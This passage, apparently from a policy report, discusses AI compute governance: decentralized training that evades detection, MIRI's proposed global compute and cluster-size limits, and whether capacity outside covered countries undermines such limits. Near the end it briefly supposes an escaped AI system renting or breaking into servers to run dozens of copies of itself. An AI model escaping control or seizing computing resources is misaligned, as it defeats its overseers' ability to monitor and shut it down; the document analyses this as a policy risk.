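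Large companies have their own reason to link distant sites, since few places can supply enough electricity for the biggest clusters. Rahman describes a 2025 study by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov that found this technically feasible, using the example of 23 large data centers drawing a combined 10 gigawatts. Officials could still see each of those campuses, but they would have more trouble with networks of small contributors. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) treat such networks separately in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, but warn that both arrangements could make training harder to detect and shut down.

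Some researchers want AI training to be decentralized. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents its method as a way for networks of smaller actors to train capable models without centralized infrastructure. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits, including less concentration of power and access to data that owners want to keep private. They add that export controls remain relevant because a decentralized training run still needs chips.

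For regulators, the main consequence is that the scattering of capacity is a weaker safeguard than it used to be. Rahman concludes that a limit on cluster size may not work on its own, and recommends combining a stricter registration rule with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

### Proposed international limits

The most detailed proposal for a global limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues, who work there, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict training everywhere. It uses three thresholds:

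- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations is banned.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations requires approval and monitoring.
- Clusters of more than 16 H100e may exist only in monitored facilities.

MIRI's limit is sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order was about 3,000 times as high as that limit. Under MIRI's limit, a university department with three eight-chip servers in one room would have to move them to a monitored site.

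The limit on cluster size is so low because MIRI's limit for training is only 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 16 H100e can perform about 5 × 10²² operations in 90 days, so it would need about five years to reach the training limit. By comparison, the 760 H100s at which the US remote-access rule takes effect could perform 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, more than twice that limit.

Better algorithms would weaken these thresholds. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100e to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. Consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring them would be practical and consider it morally undesirable. They therefore also propose banning some AI research, which is probably the most controversial part of the plan.

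The agreement would let people keep using existing models, including several that took more computation to train than it would allow. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement, and they propose introducing it in stages. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also includes a hotline for AI emergencies, protection for whistleblowers and sharing of the benefits of safe AI.

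### Does a small remainder matter?

One view is that capacity is so concentrated that rules made by a few countries would be nearly enough. The United States and China have about 82% of the world's capacity, and adding US allies brings the total to about 91%. If these countries stopped supplying chips to the rest, the rest could not easily expand their 9% and would have to rely on aging hardware. Scher and colleagues think that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could persuade or pressure nearly all other states to join by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions.

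The concentration of computing power in the covered countries also gives them a lead. A developer elsewhere would have to find chips, experts and money while leading developers kept improving their models, and the covered countries could use their computing power to build defenses. Rules that aim to make leading developers test their models or report incidents achieve most of their benefit if they cover most of the capacity.

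The opposing view is that a limit on dangerous AI fails if anyone can get around it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that catastrophe is likely if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods. On this view, the danger depends on whether the remainder exceeds a fixed threshold, whatever the world's total. Scher and colleagues argue that although new chips will soon outnumber older ones, the risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips". They also doubt that better defenses would help in time, because some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may be much easier to carry out than to stop.

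MIRI's own estimates suggest that partial coverage would delay AI development. In late 2025, it thought a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years. That is a significant delay, but MIRI wants a halt that could last decades.

The two sides partly disagree about what the rules are for. If the goal is to make the leading companies safer, exempting 1% of capacity matters little. If the goal is to prevent a particular kind of model from existing, the calculations above favor MIRI's side, since 1% is more than enough for the largest known training run. An escaped AI system is a harder case still, because even a thousandth of that 1% would be 480 H100e, enough to run 60 copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B.

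However, governments may still be able to control chips that no rule covers. Most of the capacity not covered by developer laws is in countries such as Britain, Japan and Malaysia, which could pass such laws or order an operator to disconnect a customer. An escaped AI system would also have to rent or break into someone's servers, and the owner could turn them off after noticing it.

Hidden chips are a more serious problem for a strict limit. At Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days if one developer had them all. The Chinese government could search for these chips far more easily than any foreign government. A coalition without China would face all of China's roughly 3.2 million H100e, including the smuggled chips, and the Chinese government could concentrate them on a single project.
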